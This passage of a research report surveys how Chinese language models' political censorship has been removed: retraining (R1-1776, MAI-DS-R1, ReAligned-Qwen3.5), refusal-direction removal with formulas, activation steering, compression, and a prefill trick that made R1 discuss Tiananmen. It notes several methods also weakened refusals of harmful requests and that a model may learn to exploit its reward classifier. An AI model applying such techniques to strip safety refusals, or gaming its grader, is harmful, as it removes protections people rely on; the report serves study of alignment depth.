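Results for the smaller model don't necessarily apply to the larger one. Meta pretrained Llama, so DeepSeek's pretraining text could not have introduced political control directly, and any control in the distilled model probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples. The full R1 also went through DeepSeek's pretraining and reinforcement learning. The smaller model is much easier for outsiders to study because it needs about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, roughly a tenth of what the full model needs. The same audit found that refusals returned in the smaller model after compression to 8 bits.

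### What Perplexity did not disclose

The largest gap in Perplexity's account is who or what wrote the 40,000 answers. The Decoder notes that Perplexity has not disclosed its exact sources for the answers or the reasoning. If each answer took half an hour, writing them all by hand would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time for the four weeks between the two releases. A language model therefore probably wrote most of them, perhaps with help from Perplexity's search engine.

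The effect of the retraining depends on which model wrote the answers. If R1 itself wrote them after someone induced it to reason, the retraining mostly brought out knowledge that R1 already had. If another company's model wrote them, R1-1776 may have learned new facts from it, along with that model's mistakes and political leanings. Outsiders don't know which model it was, so they can't tell which of these happened, or whether the errors about Qin Yongmin came from the examples or from R1 itself. They also can't inspect the examples to see whether they were neutral.

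Perplexity released the model's weights under the MIT license, which allows anyone to use, change and sell copies, but it did not release the training data or the list of 300 topics. Outsiders therefore can't confidently identify topics that were missing from the training data. R1-1776 refused none of Naseh and colleagues' questions, which is good evidence that the retraining works on prompts Perplexity did not choose. But those questions often concern Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xi Jinping, which are almost certainly on Perplexity's list, so the result can't show how well the retraining works on topics outside the training data. The mix of languages is also unknown, so if the model did badly in Korean, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had seen too few Korean examples.

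Perplexity did not disclose how much computing power it used, such as the number of processors or the hours of training. Naseh and colleagues consider post-training a model of this size beyond the resources of academic researchers. R1-1776 shows that a company could do the work within weeks, but it may still have been expensive.

Perplexity has described its training method only in outline. NeMo can update all of a model's weights or leave them fixed and train a small set of additional ones. Perplexity has not specified which it did, how many times it went through the data, or whether it mixed in ordinary mathematics problems to preserve R1's reasoning. The weights of R1 and R1-1776 are public, so a researcher could recover some of this by subtracting one set from the other. But the subtraction would not show which examples caused a given change. If the political examples were only part of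 the training data, the difference would also be larger than the change needed to stop the censorship.

### Present availability

Perplexity has put both sets of weights on Hugging Face, and the license lets people keep using and sharing their copies. However, Perplexity has probably stopped selling access to the hosted version of R1-1776. The automation software company UiPath still listed it among Perplexity's supported models in July 2025, in its *Release notes* (2025). BazaarLink, which resells access to models, lists the model as retired on May 1, 2026. In November 2026, the larger marketplace OpenRouter still had a page for R1-1776 but showed no price for it, although it showed prices for Perplexity's main search models. A reseller's page is weaker evidence than an announcement from Perplexity would be.

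Other products may still use some of the work. OpenRouter's listing describes Sonar Reasoning, a Perplexity search model based on DeepSeek-R1, as "uncensored", and shows no price for that model either. It still shows a price for the related Sonar Reasoning Pro, which is also based on R1. The listing does not specify whether either model uses R1-1776's weights.

Perplexity has continued to retrain Chinese models but has apparently not released another decensored one. In July 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the company would post-train Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. KrASIA's *Perplexity AI taps Kimi K2 for model training* gives Kimi's strong benchmark results as the reason. In April 2026 Perplexity announced research on post-training Alibaba's Qwen models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Perplexity, 2026). It said it aimed to improve search,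 citations, instruction following and efficiency, and did not mention censorship. Perplexity may have removed political controls from these models during this work, but it has published no test like the one it ran on R1-1776.

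## Other decensored models and how they were made

Perplexity decensored R1 by training it on new answers. Other developers have erased part of a Chinese model's internal activity, retrained from the base model, removed weights, or steered the model while it runs. Each method tests the original controls differently. If erasing one small part of the model's activity ended all the censorship, the controls would have to be fairly simple. Retraining from the base model shows what censorship remains without the original developer's post-training.

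Many of these projects use Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39 percent of the fine-tuned models that appeared on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen.

### Retraining on new answers

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its own retrain of R1, in April 2025. *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's write-up of the model, describes training it on about 350,000 multilingual examples that the company developed on topics where R1 had shown bias. Microsoft added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

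Microsoft had R1 write the reasoning traces and answers for both sets. Any improvement on political questions therefore came mostly from knowledge already in R1. Microsoft does not explain how it got acceptable answers from a model that censors its answers to most such questions. It may have sampled several answers to each question and kept the best, or made R1 reason before it replied, as Naseh and colleagues did.

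The company then compared its model with R1 and R1-1776. The political test had about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks, and the test of harmful requests had 320 prompts.

| Measure | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics that the model answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of the answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that the model fulfilled | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
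| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Microsoft used almost nine times as many examples on biased topics as Perplexity had prompts, yet its model answered only about seven more of the 3,300 test prompts than R1-1776. The models differ more in relevance, a score Microsoft introduced to catch answers that are uncensored but off topic. R1-1776's lower score is consistent with Naseh and colleagues' finding that it answers everything but often inaccurately. However, the relevance score doesn't measure accuracy, and Microsoft chose both the training topics and the test.

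The test also offers some evidence of how R1-1776 handles languages other than English, which Perplexity's own figures do not establish. A score of 99.1 percent means about 30 failures. If each language had 300 prompts and all the failures were in one language, R1-1776 would still have answered about 90 percent of that language's prompts.

Perplexity's retraining made R1 worse at mathematics in Chinese, which the company's own benchmarks did not show. R1-1776 scored more than 8 points lower than R1 on Chinese problems, although its English score hardly changed. The Chinese test has 250 problems, so R1-1776 solved about 21 fewer, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Perplexity's training examples may have disrupted the way R1 reasons in Chinese, perhaps because few of them were in that language.

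R1-1776 also fulfilled slightly more harmful requests than R1, while Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled fewer than half as many. A developer can therefore remove political refusals and strengthen other refusals in the same round of retraining. Because Microsoft trained on examples for both purposes together, its results don't show what the political examples would have done alone. MAI-DS-R1 was never widely used as a service. No provider on OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page has offered it since December 12, 2025.

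In 2026, Eric Hartford of Lazarus AI made ReAligned-Qwen3.5, a family of retrained Qwen models that includes the 27-billion-weight version on Featherless' *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* page. He was more selective about training prompts than Perplexity, which had chosen them by topic. He put a wide range of sensitive prompts to the original Qwen3.5 and kept only those that drew a refusal or a slanted answer, according to Lazarus AI's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B*. Leaving out the questions that Qwen already answered well should reduce the damage to its other abilities.

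Hartford selected the prompts with a small classifier, which he had trained on about 1.5 million samples to estimate whether an answer reflects the Chinese government's framing. He fine-tuned Qwen on factual answers to these prompts, then used the classifier's estimates as scores in reinforcement learning, with the same group-based procedure that DeepSeek used for R1. He also rewarded the model for writing coherently and for refusing harmful, non-political requests.

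Lazarus AI reports that the share of biased responses fell from 84.2 to 4.1 percent, close to the 3.1 percent it measured for GPT-4o. Bias fell from 98.1 to 5.2 percent on "hard" censorship and from 81.4 to 3.8 percent on "soft" censorship, so slanted answers decreased along with refusals. But if the classifier used in training also scored this test, the model was trained on the measure used to judge it. Lazarus AI recommends human evaluation to check whether the model has learned to exploit the classifier.

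The classifier rewards answers grounded in historical evidence, international reporting and academic work, which Hartford calls "International Institutional Consensus". Lazarus AI acknowledges that the model may overcorrect toward the views of Western institutions. The company says it is preparing versions of Qwen3.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

Hobbyists do the same on a smaller scale. Featherless' *Qwen3-4B-Instruct-China-Uncensored* describes a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that the user joaocarloscruz trained on the GreatFirewall-DPO dataset. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

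### Removing a direction

The programmer Leonard Lin decensored a Chinese model in June 2024, eight months before Perplexity did. Lin spent a weekend finding out whether Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct was a suitable starting point for other models. Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024) describes the project, which produced a dataset and an altered model, both named deccp.

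Lin was not an expert on Chinese censorship, so he had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude suggest sensitive topics and variations on questions. He put the questions to a copy of Qwen2 on his own computer and kept the roughly 95 that it reliably refused to answer. These covered the Tiananmen massacre, lesser-known protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights and ways around the Great Firewall. Lin also wrote a smaller set of similar questions about other countries, which Qwen2 answered.

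Checking by hand was necessary because Qwen2's behavior was erratic. When Lin asked three times what was happening to the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, he got two different state-aligned answers and one refusal. Willison (2024) noted in a summary of the project that wording also mattered. A question about Taiwan's "political status" produced the claim that Taiwan has never been a country, while "tell me about Taiwan" produced a fairly ordinary description of a self-governing island.

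To remove the refusals, Lin used direction removal, which hobbyists call abliteration. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The average activations differ between questions the model refuses and questions it answers. If *μ*ᵣ is the average for refused questions and *μ*ₐ the average for answered ones, the direction most associated with refusing is

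$$v = \frac{\mu_r - \mu_a}{\lVert \mu_r - \mu_a \rVert}$$

The method then subtracts from each activation *h* whatever part of it lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if *v* is (1, 0) and an activation is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). This removes the number that signaled a refusal and leaves the other unchanged. A real model has thousands of numbers in each layer. Lin made the change permanent by editing the weights, so the altered model runs like any other.

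The edit reduced the refusal rate on Lin's questions from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent and barely affected Qwen2's general ability. The model's overall score on MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks, went from 43.5 to 42.9 percent. Scores in individual categories are too noisy to interpret. One programming category fell from 100 percent to zero, probably because it contained very few problems.

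The new answers were much less encouraging, because Lin's edit had removed a refusal and uncovered a state-aligned answer. Before the edit, Qwen2 always refused the English question about Uyghur detention camps, but in Chinese it answered that the camps were a lie invented by people with bad intentions. After the edit, it said in English that they were a "complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives".

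This would be expected if Qwen2 had learned refusals and the official account separately. Lin found over 80 percent fewer refusals when he asked the same questions in Chinese, but the Chinese answers were often propaganda or invention. For example, Qwen2 refused a question in English about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022, but when asked in Chinese it told the story of a woman named Liu Qiao'er who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. Direction removal can stop a model from declining such a question, but it does not make the answer true.

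The project was small, and a 20 percent refusal rate on 95 questions is only about 19 refusals. In the code repository, *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, Lin calls the work a proof of concept and warns that the questions were checked only against this one model. Lin published the questions, the code and the altered weights, so others can repeat the test, which they cannot do with Perplexity's test.

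Later developers have combined direction removal with retraining. The hosting company FriendliAI carries a description of one such model. Its makers had subject experts compile 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations, then expanded these into 3,934 sensitive and 3,934 neutral prompts, which they used to find the direction. They also trained the model on pairs of answers that people and three other open models had judged or revised according to written principles. This training addresses the weakness in Lin's result because it shapes what the model answers as well as whether it answers.

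### Starting again from the base model

Lin recommended that people who dislike a Chinese model's political answers avoid the post-trained version. Some developers also release the base model, as Alibaba did with Qwen2, and anyone can fine-tune it into an assistant with their own examples. This skips the stage where the developer rewards refusals and approved answers.

Dolphin Qwen2 is another decensored model, from a series created by Hartford, who later made ReAligned-Qwen3.5. Lin wrote that the Dolphin models based on Qwen2 did not seem to have significant problems from Chinese reinforcement learning. He gave no refusal rate, so this is one person's impression, and it provides little evidence of whether the models omit information or slant their answers.

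The method could be a cleaner test than retraining a finished assistant. Alibaba's post-training played no part, so any political control in the new model must come from the pretraining text or the new examples. Lin thought pretraining might still have left problems and advised users to test for them.

Starting again also discards the useful part of the original developer's post-training. Dolphin Qwen2 scored 41.2 percent on Lin's overall benchmark, compared with 43.5 percent for Alibaba's own assistant. It did better on trivia and reading comprehension but much worse on common-sense questions, at 26 percent against 58. The loss would be far greater for R1, because its reasoning came largely from post-training. A developer who started from DeepSeek-V3-Base would have to reproduce hundreds of thousands of reasoning examples before addressing the censorship.

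Developers can keep some of that work through distillation, training an American model on a Chinese model's outputs to copy its skill at a task without copying its weights. In 2026 the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance tasks to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a company post by cgorlla, reports that the DeepSeek model's answers to politically sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the testers expected. The distilled model answered such questions the same way as the original GPT-OSS-120B.

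Albergotti (2026) gives another example in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. One of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT's result is consistent with Naseh and colleagues' finding that distillation passes on censorship when the training examples contain it. Finance problems rarely involve politically sensitive topics such as Xinjiang, so CTGT's training examples probably contained little censorship.

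### Compression with removal

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing released a smaller, decensored R1 in November 2025. Multiverse's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) says the company removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, or at least 45 percent. Tangermann's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* puts the reduction at 55 percent.

Multiverse's compression uses tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that replaces a large table of numbers with several smaller, connected ones. In the simplest case, two tables replace one. A 1,000-by-1,000 table holds a million numbers, but if its contents are repetitive enough, the product of a 1,000-by-100 table and a 100-by-1,000 table can approximate it with only 200,000, losing whatever detail the smaller tables can't represent.

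Multiverse says its team used the same analysis to find and remove the "specific weights storing political topic restrictions". The team then trained the compressed model further to restore its accuracy, which the company calls healing. Multiverse reports "minimal" losses on six benchmarks of knowledge, language and mathematics.

If this account is right, DeepSeek's controls occupy weights that a developer can remove without much damage to anything else. But Multiverse has published only examples for this model, not refusal rates, and a few good answers can't establish that the censorship is gone. Tangermann reports that the model discussed the dangers of Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits, where the original had repeated government talking points.

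Healing also makes it unclear what removed the censorship. Multiverse has not described the data it used for healing. If that data included factual answers to political questions, healing was itself a retrain like Perplexity's and could have removed the censorship without the cut. Testing the model after the cut but before healing would separate the two effects, but Multiverse reports no such test.

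In July 2026 Multiverse Computing used what it describes as weight removal on two newer Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) says that both now respond to sensitive questions roughly as often as Meta's Llama 3.3 and a model from the French company Mistral. Its internal test mixed Chinese political prompts with other sensitive prompts and attempts to get around safety training. GLM lost 4 points on a command-line benchmark and gained about 4.6 on a programming benchmark. Qwen lost about 3.5 points on an instruction-following test.

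Multiverse's later work gives a rough idea of what compression does without deliberate decensoring. In September 2026 it released Quasar 1.1, a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them at a time. Multiverse cut the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 148. Its *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* reports that GLM-5.2 refused 71.18 percent of politically sensitive prompts and Quasar 1.0, an earlier compressed version, refused 63.75 percent. The company says that compression doesn't change the restrictions. For Quasar 1.1 it added a separate method, steering, and the refusal rate fell to 41 percent.

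### Steering a running model

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes an answer and can leave the stored weights untouched. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, all of Multiverse, developed the version that the company later used in Quasar. It starts from the same idea as direction removal, a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones. The difference is that steering adds a chosen amount of that direction instead of erasing it:

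$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, v$$

Here *s* is a scale that the researchers estimate for each layer, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model toward answering and a positive one toward refusing. The researchers tested both. A positive *α* raised refusals of questions about world politics from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent and modestly increased refusals of ordinary requests. When they tried to reach 100 percent, the model refused almost everything.

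The main difficulty is finding a direction that affects political refusals and little else. The researchers' best method divides the difference between the averages by the ordinary variation among answered prompts. In simplified form,

$$v \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_r - \mu_a)$$

where Σ describes how activations vary among the answered prompts and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that refused and answered prompts differ by 2 units along each of two independent directions. Answered prompts have a variance of 4 along one of them and 0.25 along the other. The division gives the more variable direction a weight of about 0.5 and the steadier one about 8. Steering then relies mainly on the direction that ordinary questions seldom use, which should disturb ordinary answers less.

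The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to score each answer +1 for a refusal or −1 for a real attempt to answer. They averaged the scores over five answers to each prompt, giving more weight to answers the model was more likely to produce, and counted a positive average as a refusal. The judge's instructions also counted state-aligned narratives, changes of subject and sanitized accounts as refusals, so the category is much broader here than in Lin's project.

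The main target was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its refusal rate on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics fell from 92.35 to 23.82 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider the censorship completely removed, because they estimate that a reasonable model would refuse 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, some of which incite insurrection or other serious crimes. Without a count of the prompts that deserve a refusal, it is hard to know whether the remaining refusals reflect caution or leftover political censorship.

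The steered model refused 99 percent of a separate set of harmful requests, the same share as before steering. But its score on engineering questions fell from 76.88 to 67.70 percent, a much larger loss than Lin reported for direction removal on Qwen2. Its scores in mathematics, programming and health changed little.

Two smaller Qwen models, each with 4 billion weights, gave a different result. Political refusals fell from 81.47 to 34.71 percent in the reasoning version and from 89.12 to 32.65 percent in the ordinary one. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98 to 78 percent and from 99 to 55 percent respectively. The researchers suggest that a large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while a small one merges them. This is plausible, but one large model and two small ones are not enough to show that size is the cause.

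The choice of prompts mattered as much as the formula. With 579 sensitive prompts and 562 general ones about China, the researchers reduced political refusals to 27 percent, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 82 percent. They got the better result only after expanding the data to 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, programming and everyday conversation. Most of the added sensitive prompts came from the same collection as the test, so the result is good evidence that steering works on new questions but weaker evidence that it works on new topics.

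Multiverse Computing released an edited copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking in December 2025. Its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) says the copy has no new parameters and behaves identically on prompts that the original did not censor. The company's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored* reports that refusals of Lin's 95 questions fell from 69.47 to 1.05 percent (from 66 questions to 1), but that refusals on the larger political test fell only to 25.96 percent. The edit may have worked better on Lin's questions partly because García-Ferrero and colleagues had included Lin's dataset in the material from which they calculated their directions.

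The same tests suggest that the edit also weakens some safety refusals when a non-political request merely mentions China. When the testers inserted the word "China" into harmful prompts, the original model refused 97.07 percent of them and the edited model refused 88.48 percent. On ordinary harmful prompts, the rates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were accurate. They noted that steering can bring out only what a model already knows, but they found that Qwen3 knew a considerable amount about the topics it refused to discuss, including several points of view on them. They concluded that it is very hard to remove a subject completely from modern pretraining data.

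In the following table, cost means a loss of ability or safety, since none of the developers reports what the computing cost.

| Project | Method | Data | Original model | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DS-R1 | Retraining | 350,000 examples on biased topics, 110,000 on safety | DeepSeek-R1 | Blocked topics answered: 30.7% to 99.3% | Little or none |
| ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Prompts that Qwen3.5 failed; number not given | Qwen3.5 | Biased responses: 84.2% to 4.1% | No figures |
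| Lin's deccp model | Direction removal | About 95 refused questions and a smaller answered set | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Refusals: nearly 100% to about 20% | Benchmark score: 43.5% to 42.9%; propaganda in English |
| Dolphin Qwen2 | Fine-tuning of the base model | General assistant examples | Qwen2 base model | No measured rate | Benchmark score of 41.2%, against 43.5% for Alibaba's assistant |
| Multiverse's smaller R1 | Compression, weight removal and further training | Not disclosed | DeepSeek-R1 | Example answers only | "Minimal" loss of accuracy |
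| Refusal Steering | Steering | 1,497 sensitive and 3,712 other prompts | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | Refusals and slanted answers: 92.35% to 23.82% | Engineering score: 76.88% to 67.70% |
| Quasar 1.1 | Compression and steering | Not disclosed for the steering | GLM-5.2 | Refusals: 71.18% to 41.00% | Not reported separately for steering |

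## Ease: what a cheap retrain shows about the original controls

Perplexity made R1-1776 by removing R1's censorship with a small retrain. A simple argument is that the censorship must therefore have been shallow, meaning a thin addition on top of the model's knowledge and skills, because a small retrain can't remove anything deeper.

The original controls were shallow if the retrain was small and a small retrain removes only shallow behaviors. The retrain was probably small, although that depends on what it is compared with. The second premise is much weaker, because a little fine-tuning changes many of a language model's behaviors.

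### How small the retrain was

Perplexity used 40,000 prompts, about 5 percent of the number of samples (804,745) that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek went through its samples two or three times in batches of 128, which comes to between 12,600 and 18,900 updates of the weights. Perplexity's settings are unknown, but one pass through 40,000 examples in batches of 128 would take about 313 updates.

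Perplexity's retrain may have been small compared with R1's training as a whole but large compared with the part that installed the controls. About 600,000 of DeepSeek's samples were reasoning problems, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the other 200,000 or so were political. If 1 percent of them were, Perplexity used 20 times as many examples to remove the controls as DeepSeek used at this stage to install them. DeepSeek's last round of reinforcement learning used 12,000 harmlessness prompts, less than a third of Perplexity's number. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan.

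Perplexity's 40,000 examples are also only an upper limit on the number needed, since the company has not reported trying fewer. Microsoft used 350,000 and got almost the same share of questions answered, so the dataset sizes probably reflect what each company could collect more than how hard R1's censorship was to remove.

DeepSeek, unlike Perplexity, has published its computing costs. Guo and colleagues report that training R1 took about 80 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. That is 41,000 processor-hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes the cost of the base model and another $202,000 for the R1-Zero experiment. By this standard, the training that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into a leading reasoning model was cheap too, so a low training cost alone doesn't show that a behavior is shallow.

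### Why a cheap change needs a comparison

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects how the model presents them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this loose idea into something measurable. They treat any way of adapting a model as a computer program, whose length includes all the training examples, extra weights or prompts that it needs. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

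$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here *T* is the task, *δ* the required score, *θ* the model's weights and *P* a program that can use those weights. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any program that reaches the required score sets an upper limit on it.

A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, but a 151-kilobyte program was enough for models with 3 to 32 billion weights to score well on some of the tasks tested. Those tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, none of which involves censorship. If such a small addition can make a model perform well at translation, then the fact that a small addition also ends censorship reveals little about censorship in particular.

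The model's earlier training also mattered. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining could reach strong scores, but often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to get the best results. Models that had been through post-training needed far shorter programs. Perplexity started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason and answer questions, so some of the ease of the retrain came from DeepSeek's work.

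*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) explains why fine-tuning can change so much with so little training. The researchers trained small models to count how often a letter such as *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. Many of the models kept counting *a* and added one instead of learning to count *b*. The researchers call such a thin layer over an intact ability a wrapper. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original behavior.

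The same researchers ran a test that comes closer to censorship. They pretrained small language models on simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. They then retrained the models to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Two of the six suppressed models wrote twists at the same rate as the control before retraining, so they give the fairest comparison.

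| Retraining steps | Twists, first suppressed model | Twists, second suppressed model | Twists, model that never saw any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The suppressed models recovered much faster, which is good evidence that fine-tuning had hidden the ability rather than deleted it. But the control also eventually reached 81 percent. Someone who saw only the final result, without the control or the number of steps, could not tell a revived ability from a new one. The individual figures are also noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on as few as 16 stories.

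The equivalent control for R1 would be a model with the same skills whose pretraining text contained nothing about Tiananmen or Xinjiang. No such model exists. Deeb and Roger (2024) raise the same problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, where they point out that without a reliable baseline, the number of training steps a model needs to recover information can't show whether that information was hidden or gone.

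A researcher could compare how many training examples it takes to remove R1's political controls with how many it takes to remove another behavior learned in post-training, such as refusing to help with weapons. If the political controls took far fewer examples to remove, they would be shallow compared with the other behavior. Similar numbers would reflect how fine-tuning works in general.

### Controls that act on the first few words

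Other research defines "shallow" more exactly, by where in a response the training has its effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 with their base models and found that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. Such a model refuses because it has learned to open with an apology, so if the response opens in some other way, the training does little to stop the model from answering.

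R1 sometimes behaves like this. When researchers at the Bau Lab supplied the opening words of its reasoning trace, R1 went on to describe the events at Tiananmen Square. A control of this kind would also be easy to remove, because retraining would only have to change how responses begin.

Later studies show that the depth of a trained refusal, meaning how far into a response the training still has an effect, depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the probability of each successive token in 200 unsafe responses. Training in stages roughly tripled the total effect in each of three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect has usually faded, the average effect rose from 3.3 to 9.0. DeepSeek has not published its training recipe for political questions.

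A control can also mainly affect the opening words of a response while the model's activations represent the subject throughout. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content in a model's activations become easier to detect as a harmful response gets longer. These signs are clearest in the activations at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Qi and colleagues note that safety may have several kinds of depth besides the number of tokens.

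The idea fits refusals better than slanted answers. The first few words determine whether an answer is a refusal, but a state-aligned account of Taiwan can begin neutrally and turn false in the third paragraph. Nearly all of R1's censored answers in Naseh and colleagues' set were slanted answers rather than refusals.

### Revealing facts and teaching them

Retraining can get a model to state facts it had already learned, or it can teach the model new ones. If Perplexity's examples mostly brought out facts R1 had already learned, DeepSeek's controls had left R1's knowledge intact. If the examples mostly taught new facts, the controls may have removed some of that knowledge, or DeepSeek may have kept the facts out of the pretraining text. In either case, the retrained model could correctly answer a question from Perplexity's training data.

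Sensitive topics held out of the retraining data can separate the two. Suppose a retrain covers the closure of Apple Daily but not that of Stand News. If the retrained model correctly dates the closure of Stand News to December 29, 2021, the original model must already have contained that date. The date is a better test than the cause, because a model that has just learned about Apple Daily could infer that police pressure closed Stand News too, but could not infer the day it closed.

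Deeb and Roger developed this method to study unlearning, training meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. They took sets of independent facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and applied three unlearning methods to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. If the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned model 72, the recovery rate is 90 percent.

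For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods. The unlearning had hidden the facts, and retraining on some of them brought back the rest. But for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35 percent with two of the three methods. R1 presumably learned about the events of 1989 in pretraining, so its knowledge should resemble the first case. Training designed to erase such facts mostly failed, so training that only teaches a model to avoid them probably did not erase them.

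Success on held-out facts is more informative than failure. If the model gets them wrong, it may never have learned them, or the retraining may not have generalized to them. Deeb and Roger warn that their method could miss hidden facts stored separately in a model, because uncovering some would not uncover the others.

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, applied a similar test to Chinese politics. Sanchez left the weights of three Qwen3 models unchanged and trained a small module of about 786,000 weights to adjust their output. The test paired each of 31 facts with false statements in line with the official account. A model passed if it gave the true statement the highest probability. Sanchez trained the module on 15 facts, tested it on the other 16, and repeated this with five random splits.

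The module learned all 15 training facts every time, but the average pass rate on the other facts was only 11 to 39 percent, depending on the model and the type of module, compared with 6.5 percent without the module. Even this gain is uncertain, because Sanchez also reports that one of the models, before any change, preferred the true statement for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45 percent. The two baselines evidently come from different scoring methods. The contrast with the training facts is still a useful warning that a retrain can look like a complete success on the questions it covered and do little for related ones.

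Without Perplexity's list of topics, outsiders can't run this test properly on R1-1776. They can still test whether a Chinese model already has the facts by training it on data that contains none of them. Research on unlearning suggests that this could work. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored knowledge that two unlearning methods had supposedly removed.

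### Honesty training without Chinese politics

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, from the Great Leap Forward to COVID-19. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and they kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and the other 90, with more than 1,500 reference facts, for the final test. Because a refusal counted as halfway between false and true, the selection favored questions that drew false answers rather than refusals.

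The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also accepts images as input. Each model answered every question 10 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the answer mentioned or contradicted each reference fact.

The honesty training used conversations in which an assistant has sometimes been told to deceive the user, for example by playing down a dangerous fault in a car. The user then asks whether the last answer was honest, and the assistant answers truthfully. None of the conversations was designed to cover Chinese politics. Qwen3-32B wrote the assistant's part, so the trained model could not have learned the missing facts from an American model. The training used at most about 5,000 examples, and most runs needed a single processor.

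The other methods remove the direction associated with refusals, steer the model toward truthfulness, or change only the text it receives. For each model, the table gives the best result from this last class. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the reference facts, as the ceiling.

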